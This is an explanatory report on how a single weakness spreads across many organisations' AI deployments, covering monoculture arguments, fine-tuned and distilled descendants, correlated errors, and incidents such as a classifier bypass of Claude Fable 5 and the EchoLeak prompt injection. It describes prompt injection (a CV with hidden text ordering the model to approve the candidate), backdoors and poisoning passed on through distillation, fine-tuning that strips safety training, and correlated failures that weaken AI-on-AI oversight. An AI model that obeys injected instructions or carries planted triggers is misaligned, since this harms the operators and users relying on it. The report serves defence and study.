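# Shared vulnerabilities in widely deployed AI models: who is exposed, who defends and which rules decide it

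## What is a shared vulnerability in an AI model?

A shared vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model, or in models derived from it, that attackers can exploit against many of the organisations that use the model. Few organisations train their own large models. Most rent or download one and build it into their products, so a bank and an airline may run the same model and have the same weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, notes that flaws in one "foundation model" (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) can affect a wide range of applications and their users. Security specialists had a similar worry about operating systems two decades earlier, and their argument still shapes the debate.

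### The parties

Suppose a bank has a support assistant on its website that runs on a language model trained by a *vendor*. A vendor is an organisation that develops a model and supplies it as a hosted service or as downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). The bank is the *operator*, the organisation that builds the vendor's model into its own product or work. Laws often call the operator a "deployer". The bank's customers type questions, mostly without knowing whose model answers them. The *attacker* may be one of those customers, or someone who never uses the chat and only writes a document that the assistant will later read.

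The model is only one part of the assistant. The bank has added standing instructions (a "system prompt"), a search tool for its help pages, and a connector that looks up accounts and can refund a card fee. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI model" for the trained parameters alone and "AI system" for the model plus all the software, rules and hardware around it. It also adopts an existing disclosure guide's broad definition of vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. Under this definition, a model can be vulnerable because of how it behaves, even if its code contains no mistakes.

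### Three places where a flaw can sit

Operators can have a flaw in common at three layers.

| Layer | Example of a flaw | Who has it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's learned behaviour | The model obeys instructions in a document it was only meant to summarise | Every operator of that model | The vendor, often only in part |
| The software around the model | A connector library fetches the wrong customer's record | Every operator that uses the library | The library's maintainers, after which each operator must install the update |
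| The vendor's hosting service | The vendor's servers mix up two operators' logs | Every operator that rents the model | The vendor |

The rest of this report focuses mainly on learned behaviour. The other two layers contain ordinary software, which the security industry has decades of practice protecting, but they come up again because some of the recorded incidents began there.

Industry frameworks divide responsibility differently. CoSAI (2026), a framework from a coalition of companies working on AI security, has five layers of responsibility, from business use at the top to the model supply chain at the bottom. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* has three: the platform, the application and how people use it. Its platform layer combines the model and the hosting, which makes sense for a company that sells both. For shared flaws, it is better to separate them, because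 an operator that runs downloaded weights on its own machines uses the vendor's model but not its hosting.

### Kinds of vulnerability

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose the bank has restricted its assistant to banking, and a customer finds a wording that gets it to write a poem about his cat. This hurts nobody, but the same kind of failure is serious when the blocked material is dangerous.

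In a *prompt injection*, the model reads material with instructions hidden in it and follows them against the wishes of its operator or user. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has put invisible text in his CV instructing the model to approve him for interview, and the model does so. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" for a wider class that includes hostile instructions typed directly into the chat. Here "prompt injection" means only the hidden kind.

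*Poisoned training data* is material that an attacker plants where a vendor will collect it. In a harmless case, a prankster might seed public web pages so that a model trained on them praises an imaginary brand of biscuit whenever a certain nonsense word comes up. Vendors gather text from too many public sources to inspect it all. The vulnerability is shared because every operator receives the model with the planted behaviour already in it. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have shown such behaviour can survive an operator's own further training.

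The last kind is *ordinary software bugs*, such as a chat window that crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. Unlike the first three kinds, these bugs can be traced to a line of code that a programmer can correct.

### Why a behavioural weakness is not a bug

The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title shows the difference. SQL injection is a nearly thirty-year-old flaw in websites that pass what a visitor types to a database. If the site's code is carelessly written, the database treats that text as a command. Programmers can fix the flaw completely with "parameterised queries", which send commands and data separately, so the database engine never treats the data as a command, whatever the visitor types.

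A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The bank's instructions, the customer's question and the text of a retrieved document all arrive as one stream, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize the bank's instructions, mark the document as data, or run a detector over the input. David C describes these as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and limiting the damage.

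Behavioural weaknesses are also statistical. The same input may fail many times and then succeed, and a slight rewording may work more or less often. A vendor that has worked on a weakness can therefore usually say only that the attacks it tried now succeed less often, not that the weakness is fixed. How well other attacks would work remains unknown, because no test can cover everything people might type.

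The standard account of these differences comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, listed four ways in which machine-learning vulnerabilities tend to depart from traditional ones:

1. Patches are harder to make, often close only part of the hole, and cost money or performance.
2. Many systems are inherently vulnerable, in that the vendor knows of a flaw and cannot or will not fix it.
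3. A vulnerability can be specific to one user, because systems adapt to the people who use them.
4. Published exploits are brittle and work less well in the world than in the laboratory.

Their evidence for the first point includes a competition to make image classifiers resist tiny malicious changes to pictures. The winning entry's accuracy dropped from 79 to 62 per cent, it needed extra training on over a billion images, and the same kind of change still fooled it more than half the time. They also report that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but judged it not serious enough to justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. On the second point, they add that hardening a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. For example, a defence against image changes that hide a tank may make it easier to trick the model into detecting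 a tank where there is none.

The first two items on the list still hold for language models, and David C makes nearly the same points about prompt injection. Full retraining is no longer the right measure of cost, though, because vendors now shape a model after its main training with cheaper rounds of *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). They can also use fine-tuning to suppress a bad behaviour, but the underlying capability may remain, allowing an attacker to bring the behaviour back.

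The third item would be good news if it held generally, because a flaw peculiar to one user is not shared. But its examples are a phone that learns its owner's face and a monitoring tool that learns one network's habits. By contrast, the bank's assistant is customised mostly through its instructions and connectors, and it calls the same weights as every other client of the vendor. Operators that fine-tune their own copies fall between these cases, and how much of a weakness carries over from one model to another is the subject of a separate literature on *transfer*.

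The fourth item looks the most dated. Lohn and Hoffman had in mind attacks such as a pattern painted on a missile launcher, which fails if a single frame from the wrong angle reveals the launcher. Someone attacking a chat assistant needs only to send it text, and can try again. By late 2025, David C wrote that prompt injection against working systems was regularly reported.

Musser and colleagues, reporting on a workshop that CSET and Stanford held in July 2022, give a second list that overlaps with the first. They add that people often cannot agree on what counts as a vulnerability. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera degrades its performance, but it would be odd to call that an attack. Similarly, the bank may see the cat poem as a breach of its rules, while the vendor sees a model doing what a user asked. When two parties classify a flaw differently,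 each may expect the other to deal with it.

### Who can act where

When the vendor hosts the model, it can change it for everyone at once by retraining it or putting a filter in front of it. The bank's assistant can be different the next day without the bank having done anything, unless the vendor lets operators stay on an older version. This is an advantage over traditional software, where a patch protects only those who install it. But retraining against an attack can also make a model worse at innocent tasks, and all the operators get that change too.

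Once the bank has downloaded a model's weights to its own machines, the vendor can publish a better version and urge people to switch, but it cannot recall the old one or stop holders from altering it. Vassilev and colleagues list further training that removes a model's refusals among the attacks open to anyone with that degree of control. A capable operator can also use this control to attempt a repair without waiting for the vendor, which renters cannot do.

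The vendor can't decide in either case what the bank's assistant has permission to do. Microsoft's guidance for its own AI services leaves policies, configuration and access control to the customer in every deployment model. Permissions are the operator's strongest control because they largely determine how much damage a successful exploit can do. A prompt injection produces a strange answer if the assistant can only quote help pages, but the same injection, through the same flaw in the same model, can move money if the assistant can issue refunds. David C relays a design rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email should then be able to do no more than the bank would let the stranger do.

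Lohn and Hoffman expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users because vendors often have no fix to offer. That seems only partly right for hosted language models. Operators do have to limit the damage, but only the vendor can change the learned behaviour at its source, and one change reaches thousands of operators. Because each side can do something the other can't, each also has an excuse to wait for the other.

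### The monoculture argument

A population that depends on the same or closely related systems is called a *monoculture*, a term borrowed from farming. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, a December 2005 column, Geer credits the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest with probably the first use of the term in computing, in 1997. Monoculture became a public controversy in September 2003, when *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) attacked Microsoft's dominance. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft during the US antitrust case published the paper, though it said the seven security specialists who wrote it had reached their conclusions independently.

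Geer and colleagues cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda therefore "did not have to guess much about the target computers", and an infection could cascade from one machine to the next. A backup helps when failures are random, but one with the same flaw falls to the same attack, so they held that only diversity would offer protection. They blamed Microsoft for making diversity hard by tying its programs so tightly to Windows and to each other that customers could not leave, and they argued that whoever locks users in should bear responsibility when the monoculture fails. They wanted governments to forbid any operating system from exceeding 50 per cent of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. They added that the argument would apply to any company with similar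 dominance.

The claim that Microsoft's products should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as rival systems rests on estimates of code volume, not a count of actual flaws. The 50 per cent ceiling may be too high even on the argument's own terms, since Geer later cited work by Sean Gorman that found a sharp deterioration once a single platform reached 43 per cent.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010), one of the seven, still thought monoculture dangerous but found three faults in their earlier analysis. First, computers that run the same software differ in their firewalls, settings and patches, which is why the virulent Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that amateurs look after. Third, two systems provide very little diversity compared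 with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and a network that runs both is open to attacks on either.

Schneier's first objection applies only partly to AI models. The bank and the airline have different permissions and filters, and those differences will spare some operators. But much of the variety that slowed the Storm worm was in patch levels and antivirus software, while clients of a hosted model may all use the same version. An attack on a shared model also doesn't have to spread from one operator to another. Geer's calculation for a company of *y* computers assumes that each machine has a chance *x* of being infected first, and that one infected machine goes on to infect all the others. The probability that the whole company falls is then 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*, which for 5,000 machines passes one half when *x* is only about 1 in 7,200. An attacker with a working exploit against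 a language model can instead send the same text to each operator in turn, or leave it on a web page that many assistants will read.

His second objection is harder to answer, and hosted models may strengthen it, since a vendor's security team can guard one model for thousands of operators that could never afford their own. In 2005, Geer described a similar choice between embracing monoculture for consistent management and avoiding it for survival. He also noted that there had been no great rush to diversify.

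## How does a weakness in one model reach other models?

A bank and an airline that use different models may still share a weakness, because few models are wholly unrelated. One model may be a fine-tuned version of the other, or both may have been trained on the outputs of the same third model. Even vendors that have never worked together train their models on much the same text with much the same methods. How often an exploit for one model also works on another depends on how the two are related, and researchers have measured some of these relationships much better than others.

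### Identical weights

Copies of a model have the same weaknesses, though filters and permissions will protect some operators. Counting the operators that run the same weights is harder, and outsiders can hardly do it for hosted models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. That spread makes it difficult for developers and regulators to track all the uses of a given model.

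The use of downloadable models is easier to trace. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked at 16,977 models flagged for a vulnerability on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Of these, 657 (3.9 per cent) appeared in at least one of the site's "Spaces", web applications where visitors can try a model. Together, they appeared in 1,239 Spaces. The count can't include copies that companies run on their own machines.

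### Fine-tuned descendants

An operator that downloads a model often trains it further for its own task, and others may then build on the result. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models tagged as derivatives of four small base models. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so only testing can show whether an exploit for the base model also works on a derivative.

*One Leak Away* (2025) tested jailbreaks made on several base models, each of which had five fine-tuned variants. The jailbreaks worked significantly better on variants of the base model they were made on than on variants of an unrelated one. If a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights secret, an attacker can still prepare jailbreaks on the public model.

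However, an attack on a base model does not always work on models fine-tuned from it. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) studied models that read both images and text, and found that attacks on the base model often failed after the whole model was fine-tuned. But the fine-tuned models still had weaknesses from the base, and an attacker with access only to the base could exploit them by preparing the attack differently. An operator therefore has little evidence that the underlying weakness is gone if a published exploit fails on its fine-tuned model.

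The repository data provide only weak evidence that models inherit flaws. Among the flagged models in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, 3,765 declare a parent, and only 57 of those parents (1.5 per cent) are also flagged. In the other direction, 136 flagged models served as the base for 419 derivatives. Flaws may well pass down in some of these cases.

Fine-tuning can also add weaknesses that the base model didn't have. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews work in which a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing were enough to remove a model's safety training. It concludes that a safety evaluation of the base model does not carry over to its derivatives, and that the gap between them widens with each generation. Repairing the base model doesn't fix existing derivatives either.

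### Distillation from a common teacher

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It is a cheap way to make a small model behave like a large one. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used outputs of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to train models from the Qwen and Llama families. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so any weakness it picks up from the teacher has to come through those outputs.

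Researchers have mostly studied this with behaviour they planted in the teacher. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a teacher trained on slightly poisoned data gave biased answers 69.4 per cent of the time in a targeted test, and its student did so 76.9 per cent of the time. When the bias was meant to spread as widely as possible, students showed it 5.7 to 29.2 times as often as the teacher on tasks that were new to them.

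A *backdoor* stays dormant until a certain trigger appears, so it has few chances to get into the training text, unlike a bias that affects many answers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) planted backdoors that made teachers refuse almost every time they saw the trigger. Students trained only on the teacher's written outputs picked up little of this behaviour, but students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word could pick up substantially more. An outside company that distils from a vendor's hosted service usually sees only the text, so it may be less exposed to hidden triggers than a vendor that distils its own models.

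*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) added a control group of students trained on the same prompts without a teacher. When the trigger came at the end of an instruction, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone, and only a very small Qwen student needed the teacher. Two models with the same planted flaw may therefore share a dataset rather than a teacher, in which case replacing the teacher but keeping the dataset will not remove the flaw.

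Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, "subliminal learning", in 2025. They prompted a teacher model to act obsessed with cats and had it produce only sequences of numbers. Student models trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats. If this happened widely, a company could not make distillation safe by deleting suspicious text from the training data. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, so the finding may not apply to distillation in general.

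Each of these experiments follows one planted behaviour from one teacher to its students. They do not show whether students of the same teacher also become vulnerable to the same jailbreaks when nobody has planted that vulnerability.

### How many attacks does it take to break a whole pool?

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how far a weakness in one model extends to others. Security researchers usually report how often attacks succeed against each model separately, or how well a single attack transfers between models. Neither measures how much of a market an attacker could reach with a handful of attacks.

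Their measure starts with a pool of *M* models, one request that the models ought to refuse, and a limit on how far an attacker may alter it. An altered request is an *attack*, and it compromises a model if the model's answer is unsafe. *Systemic adversarial robustness* at coverage *c* is then

*k* / *M*,

where *k* is the smallest number of distinct attacks that between them compromise at least a share *c* of the pool. A low value means that a few attacks go a long way.

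Suppose a pool has four invented models, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, and only three attacks exist. One breaks Ash, Birch and Cedar, another breaks Cedar and Elm, and the last breaks only Ash. Breaking three of the four models takes one attack, so robustness at 75 per cent coverage is 1/4, or 0.25. Breaking all four takes two attacks, so robustness at full coverage is 0.5. Suppose instead that there are four attacks and each breaks a different model. The values become 0.75 and 1. Testing the models one at a time would not reveal the difference between the two pools, because every model in both has an attack that breaks it.

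Nobody can list all the possible attacks on real models, and finding the smallest set that works is a hard computational problem even with a full list. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search step by step. They look for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat with the rest until they reach the required share. This can overshoot. Suppose one attack breaks Ash and Birch, another breaks Cedar and Elm, and a third breaks Birch and Cedar. The first two are enough for the whole pool, but a search that starts with the third needs all three. The researchers prove that with a perfect attack at every step, the count for a pool of eight is at most about 3.1 times the true minimum. Because the search can overshoot and real attacks are imperfect to an unknown degree, every reported figure is an upper bound, and a pool may take fewer attacks to break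 than reported.

They first tested the measure on small image classifiers that recognise handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 classifiers and found that the pool with the most varied designs and training had the highest systemic robustness. They then trained the classifiers in that pool further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. After this, far fewer attacks were needed to compromise 85 per cent of the pool, but the success rate against individual classifiers barely changed. This is the study's clearest evidence that a shared teacher can make models fail together without making each one much weaker.

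### Results for language models

The language-model experiments used a pool of six models (five Qwen and one Llama) and a more varied pool of eight from five vendors. Each pool was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the mean number of attacks per harmful request. The figures for half a pool were calculated from the published ratios.

| Target | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
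|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| At least half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| At least half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The two pools lost robustness mainly at different stages. The six-model pool lost about 6 per cent after DeepSeek-R1 and then, after Claude, 44 per cent of what remained. The eight-model pool lost 25 per cent after DeepSeek-R1 and only another 6 per cent after Claude. Neither teacher was consistently more harmful, and there is no obvious explanation for the reversal. The original six-model pool already had strikingly little protection, since an attacker needed barely more than one attack to compromise half of its models.

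Results from a pool of ten smaller models give some evidence that these falls do not simply mean each model became easier to break. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1, systemic robustness at 85 per cent coverage (nine of the ten models) fell by 15.0 per cent, while individual robustness, the share of attacks that a model withstands, fell by 5.3 per cent. Systemic robustness had already fallen significantly after a twentieth of one pass through the training data, and individual robustness only after three twentieths.

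### Limits of the study

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compare each language-model pool before and after training on a common teacher's outputs, but they don't compare it with a pool in which every model had a different teacher. Many kinds of fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so some of the fall might have happened without a common teacher. The digit experiment lacks the same comparison, but its individual models kept so much of their robustness that a general weakening seems an unlikely cause.

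The scoring of failed attacks makes the comparison even harder to interpret. If the search never reaches the required coverage for a request, that request gets the highest value, 1, as if it had needed eight attacks for a pool of eight models. One model that resists attack can therefore keep the average high. Once distillation makes that model vulnerable, the average falls sharply, even if the other seven are no more alike than before.

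The study's appendix describes the six parents of the DeepSeek-R1 pool as base models without safety training. Such a model might fail to give a harmful answer because it rambles, and distillation would then teach it to answer coherently. This would look like lost robustness, although the model lost no safeguard. The main text and the appendix also differ on which pools learned from which teacher, whether the Claude model was Opus 4.6 or 4.5, and which set of harmful requests some of the tests used. The exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the effect, which also appeared with other attack methods.

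All the models in the pools have downloadable weights, and the study assumes attackers have full access to them. Attackers of a hosted model have less access and face the vendor's filters. The harmful requests came from a standard set, and an automatic classifier judged the answers. Different attacks would give different counts. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Claude was in a pool, so the results cannot show whether an exploit made for a student would work on its teacher.

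### Similar data and methods without direct descent

Jailbreaks sometimes transfer between models that have no known common ancestor. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which prompts made for one open model worked on others, and some worked on closed models that the attacker could not inspect. The paper also considers using this transfer for defense. If a prompt that breaks a large model tends to break a small one too, an operator could first test suspicious prompts on a small model, which takes less compute to run.

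The cause is less settled. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), based on experiments with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, attributes it to similarities in how models represent text internally. Models might develop similar representations because much of what goes into building them is the same. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists six things that two models in a software process can share, including training data, ancestry, safety training and the tools around them. Switching vendors changes the safety training and perhaps the ancestry, but typically not the public training data. An operator that keeps its old connectors and instructions also keeps any flaws in them.

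Researchers have tested the same exploit on many vendors' hosted models less often than they have studied ordinary mistakes, which they can collect in huge numbers from public leaderboards. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60 per cent among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

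Unrelated models may agree more often than chance because a good exam question has a tempting wrong answer. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than a comparison with chance. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, other things being equal, while an increase of one standard deviation in the accuracy of just one of the two was associated with over 5 points more agreement. On the Hugging Face set, a shared company was associated with nearly 7 points more agreement and a shared architecture with nearly 8, while accuracy had smaller effects. Both shared origins and capability seem to matter, and which looks more important depends on the models in the sample.

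Kim and colleagues also found two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. An operator that chose one as a backup for the other could not have learned from the labels that they behaved almost identically.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at capability more directly. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by luck, so raw agreement always makes good models look alike. Their measure subtracts this:

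(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A value of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with capability. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But the data again come from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

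Forecasting gives a higher figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three vendors, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect correlation. Part of this correlation comes from defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome, since two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would then have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. But human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, which still suggests that consulting three vendors gives an operator much less than three independent opinions.

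### Does the vendor or the capability matter more?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in a simulated financial market. Each model decided how much to buy or sell in 64 situations. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher average scores on general tests of ability were more alike in their remaining behaviour. Having the same vendor made no significant difference.

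If the leftovers of different models are independent, they cancel out as more models join. If their average correlation is *ρ* and each has variance *σ*², the variance of the average over *N* models is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*².

Only the first part shrinks as *N* grows. Ross and colleagues estimated the second part at 0.010 and the variance for a single model at 0.021, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance.

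The result about vendors is weaker than the one about capability. The models listed in the appendix include two from each of four vendors, so at most four of the 21 pairs could have shared a vendor, and only a large effect would show up in so few. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the 21 observations are less independent than a standard significance test assumes. Kim and colleagues did find a company effect on both leaderboards, so it seems safer to say that a different vendor does not guarantee different behaviour than to say that the vendor is irrelevant.

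This affects operators that use one model to check another. Ghanem gives the probability that a flaw gets past a pair of systems as the product of their separate failure rates plus the covariance between them, which reflects how far the same cases are difficult for both. Suppose the bank's assistant goes wrong in one case in ten, and a second model that reviews its answers misses one error in ten. If the two are independent, one case in a hundred gets through. If the second model fails in exactly the cases where the first does, one in ten gets through, because the review catches no errors. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that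 several agents within one organisation may all fail on the same input if they are built on similar models.

### Why shared mistakes don't prove shared exploitability

A mistake on a leaderboard is a wrong answer to an ordinary question, whereas an exploit is an input that somebody searched for because it produces a harmful result. Two models might both give the wrong date for a treaty because they were trained on the same inaccurate web page, but this would not show whether the same jailbreak works on both. Refusals come largely from later safety training, which each vendor designs for itself, and hosted models have filters that leaderboard tests do not examine.

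Systems can also fail in the same way because some problems are difficult. Ghanem recalls an experiment from long before language models in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such shared failures help an attacker only if he can steer the systems into the difficult cases and profit when they fail.

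More capable models might even share fewer exploits. Their mistakes are more similar, but they make fewer of them, and a vendor may use the extra capability to recognise attacks. None of the leaderboard studies measured this.

The market simulation comes closest to connecting the two. In a further test, Ross and colleagues gave every agent commentary, similar to a prompt injection, which claimed that the displayed value of the asset was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the agent to trade on a lower one. They ran the test separately with two Claude models and a Gemini model, and the same kind of text misled all three. The share of the models' trades that pushed the price toward its true value fell from 100 per cent with ordinary commentary to between 42 and 68 per cent with the false commentary. When the models made up the whole market, the false commentary raised pricing errors to five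 to seven times the level with random traders alone. One kind of hostile text therefore worked on models from two vendors, but in a simulation with a single asset and against agents that had little reason to doubt what they read.

A proper test would try the same exploits on many vendors' hosted models and check whether the pairs that make the most similar mistakes are also vulnerable to the same exploits. Until someone does this on a large scale, correlated errors are a reason to suspect that two vendors' models share a weakness, and an operator that uses one as a backup for the other should test both.

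## What has happened when one flaw affected many operators?

Laboratory tests can show that one exploit works on several models, but not how vendors and operators respond when someone finds such a flaw in a product already in use. Three public incidents give some evidence of how they respond. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 from every customer after researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards. In 2025, Microsoft fixed a prompt-injection flaw known as EchoLeak in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In March 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, a free software package that many operators use to connect their products to models.

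| | Claude Fable 5 | EchoLeak | LiteLLM (March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaw? | Amazon | Aim Security, a security company | FutureSearch, an outside company |
| Who was told? | US officials, who raised it with Anthropic | Microsoft | PyPI, the site that distributes the package |
| Who could fix it? | Anthropic | Microsoft | PyPI and LiteLLM could remove the malware, but not recover what it stole |
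| What could operators do? | Switch to another model | Nothing further | Replace every exposed password and key |
| Who bore the cost? | Anthropic and its customers | Mostly Microsoft, as far as anyone knows | Mostly the operators that installed it |

### Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. That model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that someone who got slightly past the limit would still find nothing dangerous.

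Within days, Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and, as Tom's Hardware (2026) notes, has invested billions in the company. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary about the problem on June 11. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) found it unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

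On the evening of June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was an export control, which normally keeps sensitive technology from leaving the country. It did not cover US citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

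Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which appears in the company's June 30 account. By then Anthropic had tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

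These are Anthropic's own tests, but one outside expert took a similar view. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she said the researchers had used the model for ordinary defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her as calling the government's response far out of line with the findings.

The government's case came mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that officials had told Anthropic of the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. Sacks said the administration then issued the order reluctantly. Another official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the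 model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that no model was likely to be fully resistant, but it also says the government explicitly approved the release. Albergotti's source said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks.

Whether Anthropic refused to act remains unsettled. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was to do nothing, while a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. Both sides seem to agree that Amodei argued the bypass was too narrow to matter. Officials who wanted the model fixed or withdrawn that day could have heard this as a refusal, even if he didn't mean it as one. Two weeks later, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the bypass's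 severity as contested.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own measurements, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the less capable Opus 4.8 then answers them. If Anthropic is right about the severity, the technique gave attackers nothing new, and the fix has left customers with a worse product.

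### What did Anthropic's customers lose?

The suspension was a *common shock*, a single event that causes losses to many operators at once. But the losses came from the withdrawal of the model. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used the bypass against any of Anthropic's customers, and the most likely victims of an attack using the bypass would have been owners of vulnerable software, who might never have used Fable 5.

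No operator appears to have published a figure for its losses. Nolan quotes a British MP, Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model, but Carns was arguing about technological leadership and did not describe any damage. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), operators had to find and disable or redirect every internal tool that called Fable 5, including tools that switch automatically to the newest model. Moving to another model could require a new review of customer contracts, data rules and regulations.

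Most operators probably lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. An operator that had relied on the model for a year and had no older version to return to would have had a much harder time.

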